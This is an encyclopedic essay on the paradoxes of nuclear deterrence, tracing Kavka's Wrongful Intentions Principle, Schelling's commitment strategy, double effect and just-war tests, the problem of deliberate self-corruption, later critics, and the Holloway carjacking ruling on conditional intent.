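# Paradoxes of Deterrence and the Wrongful Intentions Principle

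## Deterrence, retaliation and intention

Deterrence means preventing someone from doing something by making them expect a harmful response if they do it. Parents, courts and police forces all practise it, and states with nuclear weapons have relied on it for much of their security since the late 1940s. The paradoxes of deterrence are puzzles in moral philosophy about threats that work only if the person making them really intends to carry them out, although doing so would be wrong. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka gave these puzzles their standard form in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). They centre on what Kavka named the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that intending to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong. Most people accept this principle on first hearing, but nuclear deterrence makes it hard to maintain.

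### How a deterrent threat works

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) describes deterrence as influencing another party's choices by influencing its expectations of how one will behave. The other party must receive the threat, understand it and be capable of weighing it, which is why, as Schelling remarks, threats often fail to control madmen and small children. It must also believe the threat, and believe that it will be spared the harm if it complies, since otherwise it gains nothing by complying.

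A threat is easy to believe when the threatener would want to carry it out anyway. A state that promises to fight if invaded is only announcing what its interests will lead it to do. Schelling distinguishes this from a threat to do something one would have no incentive to do before or after the event, such as calling a ruinous strike over a few cents of pay or ramming a car that fails to give way. Such a threat is useful only for its effect on the other party, since carrying it out gains nothing. The threatener therefore has a reason to bind himself in advance, because the more certain the response looks, the less likely he is to have to make it. If the threat fails, though, the offence it was meant to prevent has already happened, and the commitment is his only remaining motive for responding.

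Even after a threat has failed to deter, there is usually one good reason to carry it out, which is to make later threats credible. For example, a union that goes through with a ruinous strike loses money this year, but employers will believe its threats next year.

Nuclear weapons suit deterrence unusually well. Michael May, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, gives three reasons in *Morality and Nuclear Weapons*, a volume edited by Roberts (2023). The weapons are cheaper than equivalent conventional forces, their owners can protect them from attack, and they threaten destruction out of all proportion to anything an aggressor could hope to gain. Protection matters as much as destructive power, because an enemy who could destroy every missile and bomber in a surprise attack would have no retaliation to fear. Strategists call the attack that opens a nuclear war a first strike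 and the reply a second strike. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that deterring an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it, which requires "a capability to strike second". President Kennedy adopted the same standard in his 1961 budget message, which the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quoted as among the most authoritative statements of American policy. Kennedy wanted any aggressor to know that enough retaliatory forces would survive a first strike to inflict "unacceptable loss".

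Now suppose that the first strike comes anyway, and that it is a full one. The victim's submarines may be intact at sea while the cities they existed to protect have gone. Retaliation cannot prevent an attack that has already taken place. Nor can it do much for the victim's reputation, since a state with no future has no future threats to make believable. Something does remain on the other side of the scale: Kavka grants that retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and keep them from dominating the world after the war. But it would do so by killing many millions of people who had no part in the decision. (After a limited attack the case for replying is stronger, because the victim still has cities to lose. The moral puzzle is sharpest where the destruction is total.)

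### Having, threatening, intending, using

Arguments about nuclear weapons often conflate having the weapons, threatening to use them, intending to use them, and using them. A country can have them without threatening anyone. France could destroy several American cities, but this does not worry the American government. To threaten is to convey, in words or by how one deploys one's forces, that a harmful response will follow some act. To intend is to have decided to respond that way. A government can intend to retaliate without threatening to, if it keeps its plans secret, though it will then deter nobody. It can also threaten to retaliate without intending to, either because it is bluffing and has decided not to carry out the threat, or because it has not yet decided.

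In *Deterrence and Deontology*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (1985) compared two principles that critics of deterrence have used. One holds that it is wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do, the other that it is wrong to intend it. Only the principle about threats condemns a bluff, and McMahan found it absurd to object to a policy of nuclear bluffing because it involves deceit. A threat made in genuine indecision is more troubling, because whoever makes it might carry it out. McMahan saw no reason to suppose that any actual policy rested on bluff or indecision, so he took the principle about intentions to be the one that matters.

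The intention in question is conditional, meaning that it is an intention to do something if a certain condition comes about. Someone who says on Thursday "if it rains on Saturday I'll take the bus" already has an intention on Thursday, and still had it even if Saturday turns out fine. Walter Stein, in *The Council and the Bomb*, took an example from the record of a British Official Secrets trial of February 1962. Pat Pottle, a protester on trial over the invasion of a nuclear base, was cross-examining a prosecution witness, Air Commodore Magill, and asked whether he would press the button knowing the annihilation that would follow. "If the circumstances demanded it, I would," Magill replied under oath. Stein thought this answer contained both the essence of nuclear deterrence and its immorality.

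Magill's intention is a deterrent intention, a conditional intention that someone holds in order to stop its condition from coming about. The traveller's is not, since nobody plans to take the bus to keep the rain off. A mother has a deterrent intention when she resolves to cancel the trip to the seaside if the children fight. She makes the resolution so that they won't fight, and she may dread cancelling more than they do. Kavka calls such intentions self-stultifying because a person whose intention succeeds never acts on it. The mother wants to have the intention but does not at all want to carry it out. In most of life those two wants go together so reliably that people have no need to tell them apart.

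McMahan argues that anyone who condemns an unconditional intention to do wrong should also condemn a conditional one. The conditional intention involves the same commitment, and if the agent never acts on it, that is only because of outside circumstances that the agent cannot fully control. This seems right about a man who intends to beat his brother if the brother comes to the wedding. It fits deterrence less well, because the intention to retaliate helps prevent the attack that would trigger it.

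### Acts, agents and consequences

People morally judge both actions and the people who perform them, and the two judgments can differ. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle has done a terrible thing without being a bad nurse. A nephew who stirs sugar into his uncle's tea, believing it is arsenic, has harmed no one but is a would-be murderer. Intentions don't fit neatly under either kind of judgment. An intention is a state of the agent and seems to show what sort of person the agent is, but acquiring one can also be a deliberate act with effects of its own.

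Philosophers also disagree about what makes an act right or wrong. Consequentialists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines them, hold that it depends only on consequences. The best known are utilitarians, who measure consequences by the welfare of everyone affected. Absolutists hold that some acts, such as deliberately killing the innocent, are wrong whatever the consequences of not doing them. If hanging one innocent man would stop a riot that will otherwise kill fifty people, a consequentialist must at least compare the outcomes, whereas an absolutist rules out the hanging without comparing them. Several philosophers, including Robert Nozick and Thomas Nagel, take a position in between, treating certain rules as almost absolute but allowing that catastrophe might force an exception.

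In *War and Murder*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1961) defended absolutism in its Christian form. She thought that prudently weighing consequences settles many questions, but only within limits set by absolute prohibitions. One of these prohibits murder, which she defined as deliberately killing innocent people, whether as an end or as a means. In war, people count as innocent if they are neither taking part in the unjust attack nor supplying it with arms, regardless of how they have lived. They include people who grow crops or make clothes, the sick, the old and children.

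### Double effect and the tests of a just war

Absolutism would collapse if people were as responsible for every result they foresee as for what they intend. Suppose an innocent person will die unless I do something wicked. If that death would count as a killing by me, then I break an absolute prohibition whatever I choose, and I can only weigh one evil against another. The traditional solution is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a harm one may never intend may sometimes be accepted as a foreseen and proportionate side effect. Anscombe's example is a doctor who gives a dying patient a painkiller, knowing that it may well kill the patient before the illness does. She says everyone understands that this is very different from giving the same drug in order to kill.

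The doctrine of double effect applies only if the harm is neither the agent's aim nor the agent's chosen means. Anscombe strongly criticized people who forgot the condition about means. A bomber who obliterates a city cannot make the deaths accidental by telling himself that he intends something else, because destroying the city is his means. She blamed this abuse of the doctrine for leaving many Catholics untroubled by bombing, and the denial of the doctrine for corrupting everyone else.

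Double effect underlies the two traditional tests for conduct in war. As McMahan states them, discrimination requires those who use force to respect the difference between combatants and noncombatants, and in particular never to kill noncombatants intentionally. Proportionality requires that the good an attack is meant to achieve outweigh the harm it is likely to cause. An attack can pass one test and fail the other. Shelling an ammunition dump beside a full hospital might be discriminate, because the gunners intend to hit only the dump, but still disproportionate.

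Nuclear planners draw a similar distinction between targets. Counterforce targeting aims at an enemy's military forces, such as missile silos, bomber bases and submarine ports, while countervalue targeting aims at its cities and population. A punitive strike on a city plainly fails the test of discrimination. McMahan allows that a small strike on a remote military installation might, in principle, pass the tests of both discrimination and proportionality. But even a limited nuclear attack could set off an exchange that nobody can stop, and this danger counts against its proportionality. Strategists cannot easily remove the danger, because in almost every realistic case the limited threat would not be frightening enough to deter without the possibility of escalation.

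The harder disagreement is about what counts as intended. Suppose an army fires nuclear weapons on a European battlefield and foresees that thousands of villagers nearby will die. *The Church and the Bomb*, a 1982 British church report that McMahan quotes, holds that such deaths are part of what one aims at in choosing to fight with this type of weapon. Others reply that if the villages had miraculously been empty, the army would have achieved its purpose just as well, so the deaths were no part of that purpose. McMahan can leave this dispute unresolved because he assumes only that the uses of nuclear weapons a state must threaten in order to deter would be wrong on one ground or the other, which is hard to deny for an attack on cities.

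### Where the problem came from

Schelling described the first paradoxes of deterrence, which were strategic. Irrationality can be an advantage: a man at the door who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Having fewer options can also help. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to buy it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself. He studied what such tactics gain and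 left aside whether it could be right to turn oneself into someone who really would carry out a dreadful threat.

Two other lines of argument led to that question in the 1960s. Walter Stein (1961) edited a collection of essays by six Catholic thinkers, including Anscombe, who argued from the prohibition on killing the innocent that the Western deterrent was wrong. D. H. Hodgson, in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), raised a difficulty for people who always do whatever will have the best consequences. In the version that Piper gives in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, it concerns promises and truth-telling in a society where everyone is a utilitarian of this kind and knows that everyone else is. Keeping a promise does good largely because someone expects it. The speaker will therefore keep it only if he believes that the listener expects him to, but she has reason to expect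 it only if she believes that he will, so neither expectation has independent support. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15*, Peter Singer replied that the value of having such practices is itself a reason to keep one's word. Hodgson answered that people who formed the habit of keeping their word, even where breaking it would do more good, would have partly given up their utilitarianism. Sumner (1969), in *Consequences of Utilitarianism*, reconstructs a variant in which a lone utilitarian cannot achieve certain good results because others know that he is one. Threats are an obvious example, and Kavka credits Hodgson with a paradox about deterrence much like one of his own. Others know that once an offence has happened, the utilitarian will punish it only if punishment could still do some good, so where it could not, they need not fear him. He may have excellent reasons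 for wanting to intend to retaliate and still be unable to, because he can see no good in retaliating. The Catholic writers would have told him not to try. In 1978 Kavka took up the remaining question of whether it can be right to intend what it would be wrong to do.

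## Kavka's nuclear power: one situation and three paradoxes

Kavka answers that it can, at least in one unusual kind of case. His example is nation N, one of two superpowers in a balance of nuclear terror. N believes that only the threat of nuclear retaliation will reliably stop its rival from attacking, or from using the prospect of attack to blackmail its way to world domination. N is confident that the threat will work if it is sincere, but a bluff might fail because the rival could learn of it through spies or leaks. N also knows that retaliating after an all-out surprise attack would kill millions of civilians and set back the recovery of whatever was left of the world. The extra fallout might even wipe out the human race. N accepts that these are conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

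### Special deterrent situations

Kavka's name for N's predicament is a special deterrent situation. A person or a state is in one when it reasonably and correctly believes that four conditions hold:

1. It probably has to intend, conditionally, to inflict a harmful sanction on innocent people if it is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
2. This intention would very probably deter the offence.
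3. The offence and the sanction would both do very great harm, and the sanction would do about as much as the offence or less.
4. If the offence happened anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to apply the sanction.

The condition about intention is the hardest to meet, because a defender who can fake the intention does not need to have it. Bluffing fails if the defender is a bad liar, is a group that must decide collectively, or faces a shrewd opponent who knows it well. Otherwise, Kavka thinks bluffing will usually be promising, and he concludes that "there will be few actual SDSs". Nuclear deterrence might be one of the few. Kavka notes that writers on strategy, including Herman Kahn, often assert that it works only if the defending state really intends to retaliate, but he does not commit himself to their view. He thinks the puzzles would matter even if nobody had ever been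 in such a situation, because they would show that some widely accepted moral principles hold only if certain possible situations never arise.

### The assumption about high stakes

To get from the four conditions to a moral verdict, Kavka needs a premise about when consequences determine what one should do. He defines the most useful act as the one with the highest expected utility, which is the value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Utilitarians think one should always do the most useful act. Kavka assumes only that one should do it when a very great deal is at stake, such as the lives of very many people.

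He then restricts the assumption in three ways. The agent must be preventing a harm rather than gaining a benefit. People must be likely to suffer serious injustice if the agent fails to act. And the act must involve at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent. Without the first two restrictions, the assumption could permit a serious injustice to one person to make others better off, which few people would accept. Doing the same injustice to prevent a catastrophe that would itself involve great injustice is easier to defend, and it fits the exception that Nozick and Nagel make for catastrophes.

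The restriction about inherently evil acts is meant to accommodate absolutists. Forming an intention to retaliate kills nobody, and if it deters the attack, nobody dies. An absolutist can therefore accept Kavka's assumption and still condemn retaliation without exception. To reject the assumption, the absolutist must extend the absolute prohibitions beyond acts like killing. Kavka suggests that the additions might forbid intending to do wrong, deliberately making oneself less virtuous, or knowingly risking one's own future wrongdoing, and he grants that such additions would block some or all of his paradoxes. The Catholic critics of deterrence do absolutely forbid intending to kill the innocent, so his assumption suits them less well than it suits absolutists in general.

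Invented figures can illustrate how the assumption applies to N. Suppose an attack would kill 100 million people and N's retaliation would kill another 100 million. If N does not intend to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 10%. If N does intend to retaliate, the chance is 1%, and N will retaliate if the attack comes.

| N's policy | Chance of attack | Deaths if attack comes | Expected deaths |
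|---|---|---|---|
| No intention to retaliate | 10% | 100 million | 10 million |
| Sincere intention to retaliate | 1% | 200 million | 2 million |

Forming the intention reduces expected deaths by 8 million, and the risk that N will commit a massacre is only 1%, so by Kavka's assumption N should form it. If the attack comes anyway, a hundred million people will be dead, and retaliating would raise the total to 200 million. It would then be wrong for N to carry out the intention, for the same reason that it was right to form it, which is that fewer people are expected to die.

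The result depends on the two death tolls being similar. When they are equal, the intention is worth forming only if it cuts the chance of attack by more than half. If retaliation would kill all eight billion people on Earth, a 1% chance of it would mean about 80 million expected deaths, and N would do better to disarm. This is awkward for Kavka's own example, since he lists human extinction among the possible results of N's retaliation. Unless that outcome is extremely unlikely, N's situation doesn't meet his third condition. (A bluff that the rival could never detect would beat both policies in the table, with 1 million expected deaths, so there is no puzzle if N can bluff safely.)

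The intention also changes who is in danger. Without it, all 10 million expected deaths are on N's side. Forming the intention cuts that number to 1 million but adds 1 million expected deaths in the rival country, among people N had not previously endangered.

### Right to intend, wrong to do

This verdict contradicts the Wrongful Intentions Principle (WIP), according to which it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. Kavka thinks philosophers rarely state the principle because it seems so obvious. He finds it, at least implicitly, in philosophers as different as Abelard, Aquinas, Butler, Kant, Bentham and Sidgwick.

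Kavka gives three reasons why the Wrongful Intentions Principle is appealing. First, suppose a man is loading his gun to shoot his neighbour when the neighbour drops dead of a heart attack. Most people would think the man just as bad as a murderer. Second, if he instead changes his mind and puts the gun away, they would say he has corrected a moral failing, which implies that he had one. Third, people often find it convenient to treat an intention as the beginning of the intended act, so they naturally judge both alike. Kavka thinks the same reasons apply to conditional intentions, such as intending to kill the neighbour at his next insult.

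Kavka argues against this from the four conditions. By the fourth, there would be conclusive moral reasons against retaliating, so retaliation would be wrong. By the first and second, the intention to retaliate is probably necessary to prevent a terrible injustice and very probably sufficient. By the third, the harm it prevents is large enough, compared with the harm it risks, that forming the intention is by far the most useful act. The stakes are enormous and the risk of N's doing something inherently evil is small, so the assumption about high stakes applies. Kavka concludes that N is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

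Kavka argues that WIP goes wrong here because it judges an intention solely by the act intended. That is usually reasonable, since an intention to water a neighbour's plants does them no good until someone waters them. But some intentions have what Kavka calls autonomous effects, which occur whether or not the intended act is ever done. N's intention affects the rival's behaviour even while N fires nothing, and that effect is the whole reason for having the intention. Kavka argues that a moral assessment of the intention must therefore count this effect.

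He also suggests why it is so easy to overlook. A deliberately formed intention belongs to two acts, since it completes the act of forming the intention and begins the intended act. Usually the same verdict fits both acts, but N, like the mother who resolves to cancel the seaside trip, wants only the intention. From this we can infer only that N wants to deter an attack and accepts some risk of retaliating if deterrence fails.

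### Why a good leader cannot do it

Suppose N's leader is rational and morally good, and ought to form the intention to retaliate if attacked. Kavka argues that she cannot. She knows that if the attack came, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. She is not good if she doesn't treat these reasons as conclusive for her, and she is not rational if she does but is still disposed to retaliate because other considerations move her more strongly. Kavka calls the rational moral agent in this position "a captive in the prison of his own virtue".

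She might try firmly promising herself that she will retaliate. Kavka calls this trying to form the intention and doubts that it would succeed. It is hard to see how a rational person could dispose herself to do something that she knows she will have conclusive reasons not to do. Perhaps a few exceptional people can acquire a disposition simply by pledging. But such a disposition would still not be a rational intention, because rationally intending to do something involves being disposed to do it on account of the reasons for doing it, and all her reasons are for having the disposition, not for retaliating. People can act for no reason without being irrational, as when someone kicks a stone along the pavement, but her case is different because she has weighty reasons not to do what she would be intending.

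Kavka agrees that her disposition to retaliate would be rational in the sense that having it would serve her aims. He says this makes the case paradoxical, since it would also be a disposition to act against her own view of what she has reason to do. He gives the example of a small country that deters a larger one because it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal.

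The conclusion contradicts what Kavka calls the Right-Good Principle, which says that an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation. Apart from a good person's occasional lapses or ignorance, most people would take this to be true almost by definition. But N's leader is not ignorant and has not lapsed, and the right act is impossible for her because she is good. A vengeful leader who wanted to punish the attackers however much others suffered could easily form the intention.

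### Making oneself worse on purpose

N's leader could come to intend retaliation if she stopped being good. Since she cannot acquire the intention by an act of will, she must start some process that will change her values from outside. Kavka suggests a programme of re-education, after which she might care more about retribution than about innocent lives. He compares her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. Strategists already knew that a defender whose threats nobody believes can leave retaliation to a zealot or a machine. Kavka adds that the defender can also leave it to her own future self, once her values have changed.

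If the leader has a duty to prevent the attack, and can do so only by corrupting herself, then it can be right for a good person to corrupt herself deliberately. That contradicts the Virtue Preservation Principle, which says it is wrong to deliberately lose any of one's moral virtue. Kavka finds this principle more compelling than the other two. Looking after one's own virtue seems to include all one's other duties, so people do not treat it as one duty to be weighed against the rest.

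N's leader also risks deliberately killing, which is an unusual kind of risk. A mild-mannered youth who joins a violent street gang takes the same kind of risk, because he may turn into someone who kills on purpose. This differs from deliberately risking killing, as someone does when he drives a sick passenger to hospital at a speed he knows might cause a fatal accident. McMahan uses everyday cases to defend the idea, odd as it may seem, that a person can risk doing something that will always be up to her. For some people, having a drink means risking aggression, and someone with an explosive temper who buys a gun risks killing somebody.

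The risk is also larger than the chance that deterrence will fail. A leader who has learned to put revenge ahead of innocent lives may do terrible things besides retaliating. Kavka recognizes this in a note and limits his claim to cases in which all such risks together are small. This is a severe limit in practice, because few people would expect a deliberately corrupted leader to be wicked only about retaliation.

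Nagel had argued that the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity is incoherent. If the sacrifice were justified, making it would be right, and so would preserve one's integrity. Kavka replies that a person can lose her virtue without doing wrong, by justifiably starting a process that later makes her worse. A social worker who joins a gang to reform it, expecting to pick up some of its values, may be right to join and still become a worse person. This seems to answer Nagel's argument, which fails to distinguish the rightness of the decision from the goodness of the person who results from it. Kavka notes that supporters of double effect might excuse the social worker, whose corruption is only a side effect of trying to help. They could not excuse N's leader, because her corruption is her means of preventing the attack.

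A more practical objection is that good people are likely to fail at corrupting themselves, so N's leader would do better to bluff. Kavka answers that she can bluff while trying to acquire the real intention, and go on bluffing if the attempt fails. With enough at stake, even a small chance of success makes the attempt worth making. He then considers the reverse case, in which a government already has the intention, as the nuclear powers of 1978 may have had. Its leaders are partly corrupt, and if they reformed they would lose the intention and with it the power to deter. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong for them to become better people. This version seems harder to dismiss, because nobody in it has to undergo re-education. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, David Lewis (1984) likewise found deliberate self-corruption artificial and thought people were more likely to deliberately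 slack off in improving themselves.

Kavka asks how people would judge three leaders in N's position. The first refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen. He evidently loves virtue but seems to care too much about his own purity and not enough about other people's lives. The second succeeds in corrupting herself. People may admire her sacrifice but wonder how virtuous she could have been if she was able to do it. They are inclined to admire most the third, who sincerely tries to corrupt himself and fails.

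McMahan would give the leader's purity much less weight. Stanley Benn had objected that nuclear deterrence does violence to the moral natures of those who run it. McMahan thought it bizarre to treat the people responsible for the policy as its victims, when the people to worry about are those who will die if it fails. This is a good reason not to let the Virtue Preservation Principle outweigh millions of lives, but it doesn't make the principle false in less extreme cases, and philosophers still find the matter difficult. *Nuclear deterrence, part I* (Pruss, 2025) considers a leader who is morally certain that gaining a disposition to retaliate would prevent a first strike. Pruss used to think that gaining it would be wrong anyway, because people shouldn't come to be disposed to do wrong, but now finds the question "a bit more complicated".

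Kavka calls the three principles bridge principles because they connect judgments of acts with judgments of the people who perform them. He thinks the connection fails because people judge acts at least partly by consequences, but judge agents by their motives, intentions and character. A thoroughgoing utilitarian can avoid the paradoxes by giving up the bridge principles, and what Kavka calls an extreme Kantian, for whom only character and will matter morally, can avoid them by rejecting the assumption about high stakes. He considers both views too one-sided to represent what most people believe. By the end of the paper he is ready to make an exception to WIP, but he still finds it hard to accept that virtue can prevent right action or that morality can require self-corruption. He admits that he sees no entirely satisfactory solution.

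### Is nuclear deterrence such a case?

Seager (1984), in *Is Nuclear Deterrence Paradoxical?*, defines a moral paradox as a case in which moral principles of roughly equal intuitive appeal lead to radically different judgments of the same action. Seager allows that deterrence may produce such cases but questions whether nuclear deterrence is one of them. One difficulty is that Seager considers the probabilities crucial, but notes that Kavka himself had stressed in a 1980 paper that there is no reliable knowledge of how likely nuclear war is. Without that knowledge, nobody can calculate expected utilities in the ordinary way. The figures of 10% and 1% used above are invented, and no government has ever known the real ones.

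Kavka's argument is very difficult to apply in practice. To be in a special deterrent situation, a state must reasonably and correctly believe that a sincere intention to retaliate is probably necessary to prevent an attack and very probably sufficient. A long peace is weak evidence for either belief, since the rival may never have wanted to attack, or may have held back because the weapons existed, whatever their owner intended.

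Seager also considers a policy that would put at risk only the enemy's leaders, generals and military machinery, perhaps by using neutron bombs, whose blast and range are limited. If this were possible, N might be able to deter without intending to kill innocent people, and the paradox would not arise. Seager finds it implausible, and it is, given how close together soldiers and civilians live. Lewis agreed with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil. But he called the paradoxical nuclear case "completely bogus" and thought the paradox had nothing to do with the deterrence that the United States actually practised.

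### What Kavka changed in 1987

Nine years after publishing the original paper, Kavka reprinted it with revisions in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* and added a chapter answering his critics. Some of the revisions are small but significant. In 1978 he had said he could accommodate "the Absolutists", but he now claimed to accommodate only "some absolutists". He also added "if they could" to his claim that it would be right for agents in N's position to form the intention, which avoids suggesting that a good person has a duty to do something impossible for her.

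He also changed what counts as high stakes. The assumption now covers cases in which nobody can calculate reliable expected utilities, provided some possible outcomes of the available acts are enormously better or worse than others. He dropped the requirement that the sanction do about as much harm as the offence or less, and required only that, given the probabilities and the amounts of harm, a rational utilitarian evaluation would substantially favour having the intention. The revised definition covers actual nuclear deterrence, where the probabilities are unknown. It also makes the conclusion less surprising, because the intention's usefulness is now part of it.

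In the new chapter, Kavka reduces the puzzle about intention to three propositions that cannot all be true:

1. It would be wrong to retaliate if the offence happened.
2. It is permissible to form the intention to retaliate, since nothing else will reliably prevent the offence.
3. If it would be wrong to do something under certain conditions, it is wrong to form the intention to do it should those conditions arise.

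The last of these is WIP, which Kavka reworded to apply to forming an intention rather than simply having one. Those he calls Traditionalists and Retaliators both keep WIP, but Traditionalists deny that the intention is permissible, while Retaliators say that retaliating would be permissible. Kavka rejects WIP, at least in its unrestricted form.

Kavka objects that several Traditionalists use examples that leave out what makes the nuclear case hard. Douglas Lackey imagined a man who intends to spit in the face of any member of a certain minority he meets, knowing that he is unlikely ever to meet one. The intention is clearly wrong even though he will probably never act on it. Kavka replies that it also deters nothing and serves no purpose except to express the man's prejudice. He alters the story so that the man's family will massacre members of the minority if any of them approaches him,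 and only his known and sincere intention to spit will keep them away. Kavka thinks it is permissible to form the intention in that story. James Sterba imagined a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot someone unless he hands over his money. This intention is at least a deterrent, but it doesn't prevent an injustice. If the victim had stolen the money from the gunman, who needed it at once for an operation to save his child's life, Kavka thinks it would no longer be clear that forming the intention was wrong. The altered stories have to be far-fetched because Lackey and Sterba were arguing against a claim about far-fetched situations.

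Gerald Dworkin's objections come closer. He argued that a state must be able to justify its threat to the people it endangers by showing that they benefit from it on the whole. In the example above, the threat raises expected deaths in the rival country from zero to a million, which would be hard to justify to its people. Kavka thinks this test is too strict. Societies quarantine people with contagious diseases and allow private cars without showing that every patient or non-driver benefits on the whole. Dworkin also held that people would never accept an institution that imposed the risks of road traffic through acts aimed at injury or death. Kavka answers that they already accept the private family, in which thousands of children suffer deliberate violence every year.

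These comparisons don't fully resolve the difficulty. Unlike a quarantined patient, a child in the rival's capital is not a source of danger. The good that families do doesn't depend on the violence that occurs in some of them, and they would do more good if it stopped. Nuclear deterrence, however, works by putting innocent people in danger, and the threat would lose much of its force if they were safe from it. Kavka has shown that a practice can be permissible even though it imposes risks of deliberate harm on innocent people, but not that it may use those risks as the means to its end.

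Kavka's own solution is to exempt what he calls "problematic intentions" from WIP. These are intentions that would have bad effects if carried out but have good expected effects overall, because of important autonomous effects. The intention to retaliate in a special deterrent situation is one of them. He thinks WIP seems so compelling because people have ordinary intentions in mind, and the philosophers who accepted it are very unlikely to have considered an intention like N's. He does concede to the Traditionalists that there is something wrong with an intention to do wrong, and with the character of whoever has it. He denies only that it must be wrong to form one.

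Kavka says that this is a theoretical solution to the contradiction about intention. The difficulties about virtue remain, and the concession relies on them. He concludes that nobody knows whether nuclear deterrence is a special deterrent situation, because nobody knows whether a state could deter as reliably without intending to retaliate immorally. With WIP limited in this way, he thinks the answer matters less, because if states can deter without such an intention, they don't violate the principle, and if they need the intention in a special deterrent situation, the principle doesn't apply. That still would not show that nuclear deterrence is permissible, since its benefits might not outweigh its disadvantages and there might be other moral objections to it.

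### Deterring without intending to retaliate

In a more recent paper, *Etyka nuklearnego odstraszania i racjonalność intencji warunkowych* ("The ethics of nuclear deterrence and the rationality of conditional intentions"), Pustoszkin tries to resolve the contradiction while keeping the four conditions, the good and rational leader, and WIP. Pustoszkin argues that intending to deter an attack is different from intending to retaliate. A leader who intends to deter may bluff, really intend to retaliate, or do something in between, which Pustoszkin describes as intending to have the intention. In this state the weapons, crews and procedures are all ready, but the leader isn't convinced that she would give the order.

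Pustoszkin then widens WIP into the principle that an intention has the same moral status as the intended act, whether good or bad. On this principle, the intention to deter an attack is good because deterring it is good, while the intention to retaliate is wrong because retaliating would be wrong. The status of the intermediate state is unclear and probably depends on what the leader eventually does. If an attack comes, her choice will show whether she is moral.

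The distinction is real, but it doesn't solve Kavka's problem. He never doubted that it is good to intend to prevent a nuclear attack. But N's leader probably cannot prevent one unless she also intends to retaliate, and Pustoszkin agrees that a leader who adopts that intention from the start is neither moral nor rational. If remaining undecided would deter the rival well enough, N is not in a special deterrent situation. Otherwise, the leader has to intend to retaliate, and the paradox remains.

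Pustoszkin also considers the people who would have to launch the weapons. An undecided leader may still want the crews to be fully resolved to fire, because this makes the threat more credible. Pustoszkin thinks it would be wrong to deliberately give them that intention, because doing so would corrupt them. Kavka's good leader, by contrast, sacrifices only her own virtue. Pustoszkin still thinks that corrupting the crews would be less wrong than the leader intending the strike herself, since only she could order it.

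## A carjacking case: can a conditional intention be wrong if it is never acted on?

If N's leader manages to form the intention to retaliate, she will hope never to act on it. Someone might therefore deny that she intends to kill anyone. American judges argued over nearly the same point in a carjacking case.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the defendant stole cars with an armed accomplice. They would pick out a car and follow it until it parked, and then the accomplice would pull a gun and threaten to shoot the driver unless he handed over the keys. The accomplice testified that they planned to steal the cars without hurting anyone, but that he would have used the gun if a driver had given him a "hard time". Holloway punched one driver who hesitated, but there was no other violence.

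The federal carjacking law applies only to someone who takes a car "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". Holloway argued this meant an intent to harm the driver whether or not he gave up the car, which neither man had. The trial judge told the jury that an intent to harm the driver if he refused was enough, and the jury convicted. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by seven votes to two. Justice Stevens wrote that a carjacker who has decided to shoot if the driver refuses already has the intent the law requires when he makes his demand, whatever the driver then does. He reasoned that if the law covered only robbers who meant to shoot regardless, it would miss most of the carjackings Congress wanted to stop. Stevens also cited a 1912 Illinois case in which a union organizer pointed a gun at a worker and threatened to kill him unless he took off his overalls and quit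 work. The worker obeyed, and the Illinois court still held that the jury could find an intent to kill.

The ruling does not cover bluffs. A carjacker with no intention of shooting has still used intimidation, but the prosecution must prove that he would at least have tried to kill or seriously injure the driver if he had needed to.

Justice Scalia, dissenting, objected that nobody uses the word "intent" for a plan that depends on something the planner hopes will not happen. A man whose friend is seriously ill does not say "I intend to go to his funeral next week." Scalia also thought the doctrine would have absurd results elsewhere. A man who bought a little cocaine for himself, and told his wife not to worry about the expense because he could always resell it in an emergency, would be guilty of possessing drugs with intent to distribute them. Juries, he argued, would have to guess what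 a robber would have done in a situation that the robber hoped to avoid and may never have thought about. Justice Thomas also dissented, arguing that American law had no settled tradition of reading "intent" to include conditional intent.

Scalia is probably right about ordinary English, but this doesn't help N's leader. Scalia accepts that the carjacker has an intent to kill if resisted, and the Wrongful Intentions Principle (WIP) explicitly covers conditional intentions. His worry about evidence is harder to dismiss, since it is at least as difficult to know what a head of government would do after a nuclear attack as it is to know what a carjacker would do if resisted.

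### Does the reasoning carry over to deterrence?

Under the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a model for state legislatures, a conditional purpose counts as a purpose "unless the condition negatives the harm or evil" that the law aims to prevent. Suppose a man takes a coat from a cloakroom, intending to keep it only if it turns out to be his. His condition removes the harm of theft, so he has no intent to steal. The carjacker's condition does not remove the harm of killing, because a driver who is shot for refusing to hand over his keys still dies. Hawaii adopted the rule in almost the same words, and according to the official commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Conditional intent* (1972), the exception will seldom apply. Katyal (1996), in *Probable Failure of Conditional Purpose*, objected to the Code's equating conditional purposes with unconditional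 ones.

By this test, N's leader intends to kill innocent people. She would kill them only if their government attacked first, but they would still be innocent.

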